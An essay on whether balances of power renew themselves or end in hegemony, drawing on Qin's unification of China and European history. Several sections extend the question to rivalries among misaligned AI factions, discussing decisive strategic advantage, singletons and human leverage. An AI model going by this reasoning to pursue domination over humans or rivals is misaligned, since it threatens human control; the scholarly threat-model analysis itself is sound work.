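# Whether multipolar balances of power persist or consolidate into hegemony

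## The question and the terms it needs

In international relations, a balance of power exists when several states compete and none is strong enough to rule the others. Scholars have long disputed whether such a balance renews itself or ends with one state dominating the rest. In ancient China, rival states fought and allied for more than four centuries until one of them, Qin, conquered the last of its competitors in 221 BC and founded an empire. In Europe, by contrast, the great powers fought one another for about as long, and every attempt to dominate the continent failed, including those of the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Nazi Germany.

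Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) compares the two histories, dating the Chinese system from 656 to 221 BC and the early modern European one from 1495 to 1815. Both went through constant war, the decay of feudalism and the rise of territorial states, and in both, threatened states at times joined forces against the strongest. Yet one state came to dominate China, while Europe kept a balance of power. Hui objects to treating Europe as the rule and China as the exception, since domination also prevailed in classical Greece, the ancient Middle East, ancient India and among the classical Maya. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth similarly argue in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007) that scholars built balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, so evidence from modern Europe cannot show that the theory holds elsewhere.

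That warning matters for a newer version of the dispute, in which the rivals are AI systems.

### Anarchy, polarity and hegemony

States compete in what scholars call anarchy. The word does not mean disorder. It means that no authority stands above the states to enforce their agreements or protect the weak. Because no state can be sure of its neighbours' intentions, each has to look after its own security, a condition that Defense Priorities, in *Grand Strategy* (2024), describes as "self-help". (Defense Priorities is a think tank that argues for a more restrained American foreign policy.)

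Polarity is the number of great powers in a system. A system with one is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. Writers differ on what makes a power "great". The nineteenth-century historian Leopold von Ranke asked whether a state could hold out against all the others combined. Defense Priorities uses a looser standard, asking only whether a state belongs to the top rank of military powers, and counts the United States, China and Russia today. Kenneth Waltz (2000), the leading theorist of the view that balances restore themselves, thought the significant changes come when the number of great powers falls to two or to one. With more than two, a state can seek safety in allies as well as in its own efforts, and competition becomes more complicated.

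Hegemony means that one power dominates the others, whether or not it formally absorbs them. Kaufman and colleagues use the political scientist Michael Doyle's test, which is whether one state effectively controls another's foreign policy. Hegemony is then a matter of degree, because a power can control more or less of the system. They place it on the historian Adam Watson's scale, which runs from pure anarchy through hegemony and tighter forms of control to a single empire. Even Rome, the standard example of an empire that dominated its world, had neighbours it did not control, including the Parthian Empire to the east. Kaufman and colleagues therefore classify a system as mainly hierarchical once one power dominates most of it politically and militarily.

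A system can be unipolar without being hegemonic, because unipolarity describes how strength is distributed and hegemony describes who obeys whom. After the Cold War the United States had no equal in strength, but France still had a foreign policy of its own. In 1999 its foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, declared that the whole of that policy aimed at a world of several poles.

The political scientist Ernst Haas counted eight meanings of "balance of power" in 1953, and some writers have used the phrase to mean nearly the opposite of a balance. In the US National Security Strategy of 2002, for example, "a balance of power that favors human freedom" meant American pre-eminence. Kaufman and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a bipolar or multipolar distribution of power. The question of whether balances persist makes sense only under this definition.

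### How powers respond to a stronger one

A state that fears a stronger power can balance against it. Internal balancing means building up the state's own strength, as the United States did when it invested in nuclear weapons and other technology to offset the larger Soviet forces in Europe. External balancing means forming alliances, sometimes between states with little else in common, such as the capitalist and communist states that fought Hitler. Kaufman and colleagues say a state balances only if it aims to check a potential hegemon, meaning a state that could dominate the whole system, which rules out many ordinary alliances. A state that joins the strongest power to beat a local enemy may think it is defending itself against a threat, but it helps the potential hegemon.

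Joining the stronger side is called bandwagoning. Stephen Walt, whose work in the 1980s shaped the modern debate, treated it mainly as giving in to a threat, and found it rare. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, replied that this definition leaves out the most common motive. He argued that states balance to protect what they have, but usually bandwagon to gain something, such as a share of the spoils. If Schweller is right, a rising power can recruit followers even among states that face no threat.

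Buck-passing means leaving another state to resist an aggressor. The political scientist John Mearsheimer considers it more common than balancing. *The Best Defense*, a review of his work in The National Interest, explains that a state passes the buck in the hope that another will spend its strength on stopping the aggressor, leaving the buck-passer stronger relative to both. This can be shrewd for a single state, but if every state does it, none will resist the aggressor until late, perhaps too late to stop it.

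### Negative and positive feedback

These choices rest on a more general distinction between negative and positive feedback, which Hui takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. Under negative feedback, a move away from balance sets off forces that push the system back towards it. Under positive feedback, a change creates pressure for more change in the same direction.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on which of them prevails. Suppose the strongest power's lead over its nearest rival is multiplied by a number *k* each year. If *k* is 0.8, a lead of 10 per cent shrinks to about 3 per cent in five years. If *k* is 1.2, the same lead grows to about 25 per cent. The two cases start from the same position and differ only in how the rivals respond and what the leader can do with its gains. Balancing and the rising costs of ruling distant and hostile territory lower *k*, while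 bandwagoning and conquests that yield more than they cost raise it.

Schweller points out that statesmen and scholars have tended to hold opposite beliefs about *k*. Scholars have usually held that the more power one state gains, the more opposition it meets, which Waltz summed up as "success leads to failure". Among statesmen, Napoleon thought that "only conquest can enable me to hold my position". Dean Acheson, later US secretary of state, warned the American cabinet in 1947 that if Greece fell into the Soviet orbit, Turkey, Italy, France and then all of western Europe would be affected. A government that expects neighbours to balance against an aggressor can ignore a loss in some remote place, but one that expects a cascade has reason to fight for places of little value in themselves.

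Hui holds that both kinds of feedback operate in the same system, and that the outcome depends on the powers' strategies as well as their circumstances. *k* can therefore change. In China, successive bids for domination failed for some three centuries before Qin's succeeded, so a long run of restored balances is weaker evidence of permanence than it looks. The length of the run is still some evidence, but to judge whether the balance will last, one also has to know what kept *k* low and whether it is still present.

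### Three questions that are often confused

People who say that a system is "consolidating" may mean that there are fewer independent units, that there are fewer great powers, or that one power is coming to dominate. They often treat evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

In an invented system of twelve states, five great powers each hold 16 per cent of the total strength, and seven small states share the remaining 20 per cent. Over a century the great powers absorb the small states in equal portions. The number of states has fallen from twelve to five, but there are still five great powers, each now with 20 per cent, and none is any closer to ruling the others. Three of the five then divide the other two equally among themselves, which reduces the number of great powers to three, each with a third of the total. Nine of the twelve states have disappeared, but no state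 dominates, because any two of the survivors can still outmatch the third.

One state can also come to dominate the others without any state disappearing. If no border moves among the original twelve states, but one state's economy grows so much faster than the rest that it ends up with 60 per cent of the total strength, it may dictate the foreign policy of the other eleven. A map would still show twelve states, and under a loose definition all twelve might count as independent, but by Doyle's test they would not. Consolidation, in the sense of a fall in the number of independent powers, can therefore happen through submission as well as through conquest or merger, so it cannot always be detected by counting the states on a map.

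Europe is the obvious historical example of a system that consolidated without producing a hegemon. Hui notes that survival there was rarely at stake except for small political units, which vanished in large numbers. The number of polities fell over centuries in which no state came to dominate the rest, so those who see consolidation in that record and those who see balance are both right, but about different questions.

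### The AI version of the question

The same questions arise if AI systems, rather than states, come to hold most of the world's power. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, in a draft paper for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, ask whether a single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) will shape the future or several will do so through cooperation and conflict. They call this the polarity problem. Their "multipolar" future includes a contest between just two AIs, which scholars of international relations would call bipolar.

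Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein begin with a case in which one AI in ten is aligned, meaning that its values match those of humanity. A single winner would then have a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, whereas a large population of AIs would almost certainly include some aligned ones. They add that even if most AIs were misaligned, humans might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. A harder case, which tests the idea properly, has no aligned AIs with significant power. Several misaligned factions compete, none dominates, and humans survive as a weaker party whose support may still be worth something.

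An AI faction is a set of AI systems that pursue the same goals, together with the resources they control. Membership depends on goals, not on who owns the machines, so ten thousand copies of one model spread over several countries can be a single faction, and two models in one company's data centre can be separate ones. Counting factions may be hard in practice, as it already is for human groups. Kaufman and colleagues, for example, ask whether Hezbollah, the armed movement in Lebanon, is an actor in its own right, a part of the Lebanese state or a tool of Syria or Iran. Their rule of thumb is to count groups that act autonomously towards other powers, especially if they control armed force, and it carries over to AI reasonably well.

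The most extreme form of domination is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a machine could be a singleton, and one could form without conquest, through converging values. It could contain many independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does. Unlike an ordinary hegemon such as Rome, which dominated its world but still had to worry about Parthia, a singleton has no rival that could threaten it.

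A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. A singleton is one possible result of using that advantage. A faction could have the advantage and not use it, and rival factions could merge into a singleton even if none had ever been far enough ahead to conquer the others.

Human leverage is whatever humans can obtain from AI factions because those factions compete and value human support. Schweller distinguishes a balancer, which tries to keep two rivals level, from a kingmaker, which "sells its services to the highest bidder". A kingmaker can be much weaker than either rival. If two factions hold 48 and 46 per cent of all usable power, humans hold the other 6, and strength simply adds up, then whichever faction the humans join will have the larger share, so both have reason to compete for their support. If the factions hold 60 and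 34 per cent instead, the same 6 per cent cannot change which side is stronger and is worth almost nothing. Strength does not add up so neatly in real conflicts, and a weak party's help can fail to matter even in a close contest. According to Defense Priorities, the allies that the United States and the Soviet Union won or lost during the Cold War generally mattered less than each side's own strength, because no third state was big enough to tip the balance.

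The duration of such an order therefore matters a great deal to humans, because this kind of leverage lasts only while the factions are still competing and still need something that humans can supply. A rivalry that ended within months would leave little time to bargain. One that lasted for decades might allow humans to build up their own strength, or to work the terms they had won into arrangements that the factions found hard to undo. But a longer rivalry also carries more risk. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that long and indecisive warfare among AIs could make humanity a "civilian casualty".

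The order that follows the contest may last far longer than the contest. Bostrom thought that a singleton with good enough surveillance and other security technology might be "perpetually stable", since it could stop any internal challenger from emerging. Humans would then have no later chance to improve the terms they held when the rivalry ended. The winner would also no longer need their help, so it would need some other reason to keep its promises.

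## The case that balances restore themselves

The best-known case that balances of power renew themselves is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). The book founded neorealism, which explains states' behavior mainly by their position among other states and much less by their leaders or forms of government. Waltz argued that a balance can form even if no state wants one. Every state might want to rule the world, and their efforts would still tend to check one another, much as competing firms drive prices down although each would like to charge more.

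### Waltz's argument

Waltz assumes that states under anarchy must rely on themselves for protection and want at least to survive. Each therefore watches how strong the others are becoming. A state that pulls ahead alarms its neighbours even if it means them no harm, because a later government might. They balance against it by arming or finding allies. Waltz argues that states free to choose between two coalitions will join the weaker one, where they are safer and their help counts for more.

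Competition also makes states copy the most successful among them. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other continental powers and Japan imitated its military staff system. Imitation erodes the innovator's advantage. Selection has the same effect, even on states whose leaders misread their situation. States that keep outdated methods lose wars, territory or influence, and over time the states that still matter are mostly the ones that adapted.

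Waltz therefore concluded that balance-of-power politics will prevail wherever the order is anarchic and the units in it wish to survive, whatever their culture, technology or form of government.

Waltz's claim is also a limited one. A balance can survive the destruction of particular states. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided up Poland in the late eighteenth century, partly so that none of them would gain more than the others. Waltz did not promise peace, since war is one of the ways states restore a balance. Nor did he specify a number of great powers, though he thought the Cold War system, with two, was more stable than earlier systems with more. Only lasting domination by one state would contradict him, so a system could shrink from hundreds of states to two and still fit his theory.

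### Why states leave balancing to others

The most familiar objection is that balancing requires large sacrifices, while states that contribute nothing also benefit. If a coalition stops a potential hegemon, the states that did not join keep their independence too.

Suppose that five states face a potential hegemon and that any three of them can stop it by fighting together. Each state values its independence at 10 and loses 3 if it fights. A state that expects exactly two others to fight should join them, because it then ends up with 7 instead of nothing. If it expects three others to fight, it should stay out and keep the full 10. If it expects only one other to fight, it should also stay out, because it would lose 3 without stopping the hegemon. All five would be better off if they all fought than if none did, but if each expects the others to stay out, none has a reason to fight.

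An aspiring hegemon can influence those expectations, for instance by offering one neighbour a separate peace. Hui points out that Waltz himself counted efforts to weaken an opposing alliance as a form of external balancing. A conqueror can use the same methods to keep its victims from allying.

Waltz knew that states pass the buck, leaving others to resist a threat, and he traced this to the number of great powers. When there are several, each can hope that another will act, which is impossible when there are only two. Christensen and Snyder, in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, added that states' behavior also depends on whether leaders believe attackers or defenders have the advantage. Before 1914, European governments thought attackers did, so they followed their allies into war rather than risk letting them fall. In the 1930s they expected defenders to hold out, so they left one another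 to face Germany.

This explains why balancing is sometimes late, but it doesn't show that late balancing will be in time. Buck-passing may correct itself, because every state that falls leaves fewer for the others to rely on. In the example, once two of the five have fallen, each of the remaining three is needed and knows it. But by then the conqueror may also command the resources of the two it has taken, and three may no longer be enough. Whether the survivors' new resolve outweighs the conqueror's gains depends on how much conquest yields and how quickly.

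### Hiding, submitting and joining the stronger side

The historian Paul Schroeder examined about 300 years of European politics and found that threatened states often did something other than balance. Some hid, for example by declaring themselves neutral. Others tried what he called transcending, or rising above the contest through law or common institutions. During a crisis in the Holy Roman Empire in 1785, some of the smallest German states, which could not have stopped Austria or Prussia by force, appealed to international law and tried to form their own union. Many states joined the stronger side. After Peter the Great defeated the Swedish army, smaller powers sided with Russia, mainly to get a share of Sweden's empire.

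In *History vs. Neo-realism* (1995), Elman, Elman and Schroeder argued over what this record proves. Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman replied that a small state which hides is still looking after itself, as any realist would expect, by the best method open to a weak power. They added that Waltz never claimed that every state always balances. He expected failures when there were many great powers or when domestic politics got in the way. Schroeder answered that if balancing, hiding and surrender all count as self-help, no historical event could count against the theory.

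On the narrower question, the Elmans accepted that Schroeder had shown balancing to be much rarer than Waltz implied. They called this a real problem for Waltz and proposed to keep his theory only until someone produced a better one. Because it comes from Waltz's defenders, this concession is strong evidence about how states behave, but it is weaker evidence about how rivalries end, since Europe did not fall under one ruler in those 300 years. Either the minority of states that balanced, often late, was enough to stop each would-be conqueror, or something other than balancing helped.

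Schweller challenges Waltz's assumption that the first concern of states is to maintain their position. He argues that this describes only satisfied states, and that states often bandwagon for gain. Protecting itself from Germany was not Italy's main reason for declaring war on France in 1940, and Stalin was eager to fight Japan in 1945 more for spoils than for security. Napoleon gained alliances with Spain, Russia, Austria and Prussia as his power grew, the opposite of what one would expect if strength always drove other states away. A state caught between two coalitions can also join the stronger one simply to be on the winning side, without greed or any particular fear of that side.

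States that follow a potential hegemon for gain support it only while it is winning. The Elmans noted that states that had joined Germany changed sides as the Second World War turned against it. Bandwagoning for gain therefore raises *k*, the yearly multiplier on the leader's advantage, while the leader is winning, but speeds the leader's decline once it starts to lose. A leader that suffers no serious setback before the contest ends avoids the second effect.

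The Elmans suggested repairing Waltz's theory by dropping its assumption that states value what they hold more than what they covet. The theory could then allow for both balancers and bandwagoners. But forecasting the outcome would require knowing how many of the states in a system are satisfied, which cannot be inferred from either of Waltz's two conditions.

### Balancing against threats

Stephen Walt's *The origins of alliances* offers a different revision of balance-of-power theory. Drawing chiefly on evidence from the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, Walt found that states allied against whichever power most threatened them, whether or not it was the strongest. A state's threat to others depends on its total power, its proximity, its ability to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. This helps to explain why the coalitions against Germany in the two world wars grew far larger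 than was needed to match its strength.

Schweller objects that Walt looked only at states already facing a serious external threat. To find out whether states generally balance, one would also have to study those with little to fear and something to gain. Walt's evidence still supports the narrower claim that threatened states tend to balance, particularly if they are strong enough to affect the result, can find allies, and do not think the war is already lost.

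Walt's reply to another critic, Robert Kaufman, shows how much his theory then depends on perception. Kaufman argued that the democracies' slow response to Hitler refuted the theory, since the danger was plain. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were still ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. If he is right, a potential hegemon can delay resistance by hiding its aims, and a very strong state that seems harmless may never provoke a coalition. Walt's version explains alliances better than Waltz's, but it gives less reason to expect power itself to return to balance.

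### Nexon's charge

The political scientist Daniel Nexon thought that repairs of this kind had changed what the theory was about. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), he reviewed four books and concluded that they gave strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics. He separated three kinds of theory that scholars had conflated: that systems tend towards balance, why power is sometimes evenly distributed, and why particular states balance. Good evidence about why particular states balance, such as Walt's, is therefore not evidence that systems tend towards balance.

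Nexon's main charge appears in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a Duck of Minerva blog post in which he quoted his own conclusions. Waltz had argued that anarchy presses states to attend to relative power, and predicted that balances would therefore recur. Faced with states that hid, surrendered or passed the buck, defenders replied that the pressure had been present but something else had interfered. That reply preserves the claim that the pressure exists, but concedes that the pressure need not produce balances. Nexon added that scholars who see history as a succession of dominant powers also think anarchy makes states care about relative power. If both schools accept this, showing that the pressure exists cannot settle which of them is right about the outcome.

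A defender of Waltz could reply that a tendency may be real even if other forces often outweigh it, just as gravity still acts on an aeroplane in flight. But a forecast needs some estimate of those other forces, and Waltz deliberately left them out. Anarchy gives rivals a reason to push *k* below 1, but it does not ensure that they succeed.

### The forecast after 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Waltz predicted that other states would eventually balance against the United States. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, he called unipolarity the least durable arrangement because dominant powers take on too many tasks abroad, and even a restrained one leaves others worried about what it will do next. He argued that balancing was slow to begin because the United States was the only great power left in 1991. Earlier great wars had left several, which could quickly form a new balance.

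Waltz named the likely challengers as China, Japan, the European Union or a German-led coalition, and, much later, Russia. He expected China to become a great power almost without trying if it stayed united and competently governed, since growth of 7 to 9 per cent a year doubles an economy every eight to ten years. He wrote that a country with a great power's economy, as Japan had, could not refuse for long to become a great power. He thought the European Union had every resource it needed except the ability to decide on using them. He would not say when the balance would return, because he thought the timing depended on how particular governments responded, which could not be predicted from a theory of the whole system.

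In a 1999 article, William Wohlforth argued that American primacy could last as long as the Cold War's bipolarity, which had lasted more than forty years. The United States led in military, economic and technological power, so only a very broad coalition could match it. Any state that tried to become a second pole would also alarm its neighbours long before it alarmed Washington, and they could turn to the distant United States for help. Waltz observed that Wohlforth also expected a balance to return eventually, though the two disagreed about how long it would take.

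In the mid-2020s scholars still disagreed about whether unipolarity was over, largely because they measured power differently. The Composite Index of National Capability, a common measure described by Defense Priorities, combines military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. China overtook the United States on that index in the 1990s, when hardly anyone thought it was the stronger power, which suggests that the index gives too much weight to size. In 2024 China's economy was roughly two thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, but about 30 per cent larger after adjusting for price differences. The United States spent about $1 trillion on its military that year and China a little over $300 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

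Those who think American primacy has lasted point to the areas where it is hardest to catch up. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the United States still had no equal in advanced technology or in the ability to send forces across the world, and that its primacy had become partial but had not ended. Jennifer Lind compared today's states with the great powers of earlier periods and concluded in 2024 that China's rise had made the world bipolar again. Emma Ashford's book *First Among Equals* (2025) treats the world as already multipolar. None of them disputes that the American lead has narrowed, but they differ over how close another state must come to the United States before it counts as a pole.

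In January 2026, Walt argued in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* that events had vindicated the theory and that nobody should be surprised by the world's reaction to Donald Trump's threats (Walt, 2026). The timing supports Walt's version of the theory, in which states balance against threats, better than Waltz's, in which they balance against power. The United States had been far stronger than every other country for more than three decades, so if threats finally moved other governments, its strength alone had not been enough. Governments that resist Washington still have to acquire the means to match it before a balance exists.

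Waltz's forecast has done moderately well. He picked out China early, and its economy grew faster in the following decade than he had expected. He was wrong about Japan, which remained an American ally, and Europe did not become a single military power. If Lind is right, unipolarity lasted about thirty years, which is shorter than Wohlforth thought it could last but much longer than a reader of Waltz in the 1990s would have guessed.

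It is harder to say whether a balance returned for the reason Waltz gave. China grew rich through domestic reform and trade, much of it with the United States, and it would have had good reasons to pursue both even if it had not feared American power. Its military build-up fits Waltz's account better. Nexon (2009), in *Realism and the Great Balance of Power Debate*, accepted that Russia and China had done some balancing, but thought the serious evidence against the theory came from other times and places, such as those Kaufman and colleagues surveyed.

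### Whether AI factions would meet Waltz's conditions

Waltz's first condition, anarchy, would hold among AI factions only if no government could enforce rules on them. As long as states can cut the power to a data centre or seize its chips, the factions running there compete under the states' authority, and his theory applies to the states. It would apply to the factions if they came to hold most of the world's power and nobody could make them keep their agreements. If they managed to bind themselves to a joint authority, they would no longer be in anarchy, and Waltz's reason for expecting a balance would no longer apply.

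The wish to survive is less certain. A faction has a motive to survive, since it cannot pursue its goals after a rival has destroyed it. But those goals may not require its survival, so it might agree to be absorbed by a rival that credibly promised to spend a fixed share of its resources on them. Waltz noted that some states may likewise prefer merging with others to surviving in their existing form. He could treat such cases as exceptions because governments seldom give up their independence willingly. Nobody yet knows whether AI factions would be as reluctant.

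If both conditions held, the number of factions would still matter. With only two, neither could leave the fighting to another, but if one collapsed, nobody would be left to rebuild the balance. That was how Waltz explained the slow recovery after 1991. With eight or ten, more survivors could rebuild it, but each faction would also have more opportunities to let others do the fighting. Humans would be in the position of a small state. By Waltz's reasoning, they should side with the weaker faction, which would value them more. The small states Schroeder studied often hid or submitted instead, because they were too weak to stop a great power by force.

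The greatest difficulty in extending the theory is that balancing takes time. Imitation works only if the laggard survives long enough to copy the leader, and selection requires repeated contests. Waltz could say that a new balance would arrive "in the blink of an eye" by historical standards, because the United States left the other major powers in existence and free to grow. A faction with a decisive strategic advantage could use that time to prevent any rival from ever catching up. If it succeeded, anarchy would end, and Waltz's theory would give no reason to expect the balance to return.

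## The case that competition ends in one winner, and how Qin unified China

Realists expect hostile coalitions and the rising costs of expansion to stop any state from conquering all the others. Hui accepts that both hold conquerors back but denies that they are laws. A clever conqueror can keep a coalition from forming, and the cost of ruling new territory depends partly on how well the conqueror rules. In her view, domination is therefore as possible as a balance, and nobody can tell from anarchy alone which a system will reach.

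### How a conqueror can defeat the checks on it

Hui's aspiring conqueror uses divide-and-conquer diplomacy to keep its victims from uniting, and ruthless stratagems, including lying, bribery and massacre, to make victories easier to win and harder to reverse. It also carries out what she calls self-strengthening reforms, which improve the state's administration so that it can draw more soldiers, taxes and talent from its own population. Hui considers these reforms the most important because they supply the means for everything else.

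Waltz would have called such reforms internal balancing. Hui avoids the term because it assumes that states build up their strength only to resist a conqueror, when an army that can defend can usually also attack. A state that recruits its soldiers from its own people also has less need of allies, who expect a share of the spoils and may change sides.

Rulers can raise troops and money more easily through what Hui calls self-weakening expedients. A state may hire mercenaries through contractors instead of conscripting its subjects, sell private collectors the right to gather its taxes, borrow against future revenue, and sell government posts. These expedients produce an army for the next campaign, but lenders take the later revenue, officials pocket part of what they collect, and mercenaries mutiny when their pay stops. Hui thinks such expedients largely explain why the early bids to dominate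 Europe failed.

An example shows why administration matters. Suppose a state with a strength of 3 faces six rivals with 2 each. Together they have four times its strength. If it fights them one at a time and governs well enough to absorb half the strength of each one it beats, three victories bring it to 6, as much as its three remaining rivals combined. If it governs so badly that it gains nothing from conquest and the losers recover, it still has 3 after three victories, and its rivals still have 12.

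Qi Haixia, in *Balancing in Ancient China*, objects that Hui's contrast confuses cause and effect, and cites the sociologist Dingxin Zhao's view that the early Chinese contenders also took self-defeating measures. The theory would indeed explain nothing if a reform counted as self-strengthening only when the state that adopted it went on to win. But reforms can be classified without knowing who won, by whether the state raises troops and taxes through its own officials or through contractors. Qin was using its own officials more than a century before its final victory. Several of its rivals had made similar reforms, however, so the distinction better explains why conquest was possible in China than why Qin was the conqueror.

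### Three centuries of failed bids

China's record before Qin's rise fits the theory of balancing well. The southern state of Chu pushed repeatedly into the central plain until an alliance led by Qi, an eastern state, stopped it in 656 BC. Power struggles at home soon weakened Qi, but Jin took over as Chu's main opponent and checked Chu again in 632 BC. Chu and Jin then competed for most of a century, neither able to subdue the other, and made peace in 546 BC. Chu's next challenger, Wu, captured its capital in 506 BC but overextended itself, and its neighbour Yue conquered it in 473 BC. Three of Jin's ruling clans divided Jin in 453 BC into the states of Han, Wei and Zhao.

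Wei was the first state to seek domination in the Warring States period that followed. It attacked Zhao in 354 BC and Han ten years later, and both times Qi intervened and defeated it. Qi then became the strongest state, until a coalition crushed it in 284 BC.

Successive bids for dominance failed, but meanwhile the number of states fell from hundreds to seven major ones and a few of middling size, by Qi Haixia's account, and the survivors became far better organised. Hui's *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making* explains this with the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that war makes states and states make war. Competition pushed rulers to reform their governments, and stronger governments could mobilise more men, win more often and keep what they took, which made the next round of competition harsher. This positive feedback left fewer and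 more dangerous powers in each new balance, even while negative feedback kept checking whichever state led.

### Qin's reforms

Qin, in the far west, was long weaker than the other great powers and mostly on the defensive. Between 419 and 385 BC it lost strategic land on the west bank of the Yellow River to Wei. In 356 BC its minister Shang Yang began reforms, many of which followed Wei's example.

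Qin removed the hereditary nobility from government and appointed officials on merit. A hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages allowed the court to reach individual households. The state gave land to every registered man to encourage farming, then taxed almost everything above subsistence. By one estimate, it took nearly two thirds of what a household produced, though Hui notes that historians have not studied the total burden systematically. All men owed military service. Soldiers who won could expect land, honours and servants, while those who deserted, surrendered or lost faced torture or death.

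Little of this was new, but Qin carried it further than any other state. Its late start helped, since it could choose from methods other states had spent centuries testing. Qin could also claim, fairly plausibly, that it only wanted to recover its former place among the great powers.

Qin started wars far more often after its reforms began. By Hui's count, it started 11 of the 161 wars involving at least one great power from 656 to 357 BC, or about one every 27 years. From 356 to 221 BC, it started 51 of 95, or more than one every three years. The overall frequency of such wars rose much less, so a general increase in warfare does not fully explain the change.

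### One rival at a time

Qin's first difficulty was distance, because every eastward campaign took its armies further from home. Qin therefore took land piece by piece, starting with the nearest. Each gain became a base that shortened the supply lines for the next campaign and protected the army's rear and flanks.

In the early years, Qin used deceit to make up for its weakness. In 341 BC, it invaded Wei just after Qi had beaten Wei's army. Qin's commander doubted that he could win a battle, so he invited Wei's commander to his camp to discuss peace, captured him, and took territory with little fighting.

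A larger fraud followed in 312 BC, when Qi and Chu were still the two strongest states in the system and were allies. Qin's king offered Chu's king 600 *li* of territory to break the alliance (a *li* is roughly half a kilometre). Chu broke it, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. The furious king of Chu launched two badly planned attacks, lost both, and gave up 600 *li* and two cities. Qi did not intervene.

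Over the next three decades Qin broke the other powers one by one. In 293 BC it destroyed the best troops of Han and Wei, and neither state was a great power again. Qi still seemed the greater threat, because its conquests had frightened its neighbours and Qin did not match its power until 288 BC. In 284 BC Qin joined Han, Zhao, Wei and Yan in an attack that nearly destroyed Qi. This was balancing of the kind Waltz describes, and it succeeded, but it removed the rival whose ambitions had drawn attention away from Qin's. The other states saw clearly that Qin was the main threat only after Qi's defeat, and by then most of them were badly weakened.

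Zhao was the exception. It had created a strong cavalry in 307 BC, but had used its strength for its own conquests. As Qin prepared to invade Chu in 279 BC, it asked Zhao for peace to avoid being attacked from behind. Zhao agreed, and Qin seized the western half of Chu. Qin attacked Zhao itself in 262 BC. Zhao's army held out for two years under an able commander, until Qin bribed officials at the Zhao court to have him dismissed. Zhao suffered a crushing defeat in 260 BC, and by 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system.

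In 236 BC Qin switched from piecemeal gains to outright conquest. Its strategist Li Si had warned the king that delay would give the other states time to recover and form another alliance. Han and Wei had by then shrunk to the size of single prefectures, and Zhao and Chu had lost about half their land. Qin conquered Han in 230 BC, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. For the war against Chu it mobilised 600,000 men from its own population, without allies. The defeated states were easier to absorb because their own reforms had given them working bureaucracies, so Qin could turn whole states into prefectures and counties under its own officials.

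### Why the six neither combined nor caught up

Other states responded to Qin's 51 wars of expansion with only eight alliances. Qin defeated or broke up five of them, and the other three beat it, but not decisively. It won 47 of the 51 wars. That figure probably overstates its strength, because a state that chooses when to attack can wait for a victim that is isolated or already at war. Qin won three of the five wars that others started against it.

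The choice was often easy, since Qin's six targets fought one another in 27 of the same 95 wars. Hui considers this an undercount, because her figures leave out wars between states that had both lost great-power status. The six understood the case for uniting, a strategy called *hezong* that diplomats promoted from the 330s BC. Qin's diplomat Zhang Yi thought it hopeless: "Even blood brothers fight over money." States that lost land to Qin often tried to compensate by taking land from a neighbour. In 251 BC, after Qin had inflicted heavy losses on Zhao, Yan attacked Zhao as well.

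Qi's absence from later coalitions against Qin also mattered. Qi had led the resistance to Wei and joined successful coalitions against Qin. In 284 BC, states that it might later have rescued helped to cripple it, and it then turned towards neutrality. According to Qi Haixia, the state took no part in the last three coalitions against Qin, between 259 and 241 BC.

Qi Haixia also offers a rival explanation for the weak response to Qin. The norms of the time allowed a great power to take cities from another great power or annex a middling state, but not to annex another great power entirely. Wei and Qi broke this rule and provoked fierce coalitions, whereas Qin for a long time took only parts of its rivals' territory. The argument explains well why Qin seemed less frightening than Qi, but Qi Haixia's own list of eleven coalitions supports it only weakly. Coalitions succeeded in four of the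 five cases in which the target had violently annexed a large state, and in three of the other six. But the eight coalitions against Qin succeeded half the time in both groups. There are too few cases to separate the effect of Qin's restraint from that of its bribes or its armies.

After 260 BC, even governments that recognised the danger from Qin had reason not to fight. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through the last decades of the contest, wrote that states that submitted to Qin lost their land bit by bit, while those that kept rescuing weak neighbours exhausted their own armies. The states certainly met Waltz's condition of wishing to survive, but that did not mean they knew how to.

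Imitation failed for a related reason. All six states had made some self-strengthening reforms early on, but by 284 BC all except Zhao had suffered heavy defeats and had little left to start again with. Qin made recovery harder by killing defeated soldiers in large numbers, a policy of "attacking not only territory but also people". Han and Wei became so demoralised that they gave up land without fighting.

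T. Greer, who writes the blog The Scholar's Stage, doubts that danger produces reform. Comparing the Warring States with early modern Europe and with Japan between 1467 and 1603, Greer finds that rulers often reformed in peacetime, for economic or legal reasons, and that many states stayed weak despite suffering terrible wars. In Greer's account, strong states are more likely to survive war, but war doesn't make them strong. Waltz relied on the same process of selection and thought it would leave a set of similar competitors, but it can also continue until only one state remains.

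### Chance, geography and the life of the empire

Qin's victory was not certain even after it held half the territory. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from Wei drove Qin's armies back to the Yellow River. Hui points out that this was the only anti-Qin alliance with a unified command. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after that. Hui (2005) also rejects the belief that China was destined for a single empire.

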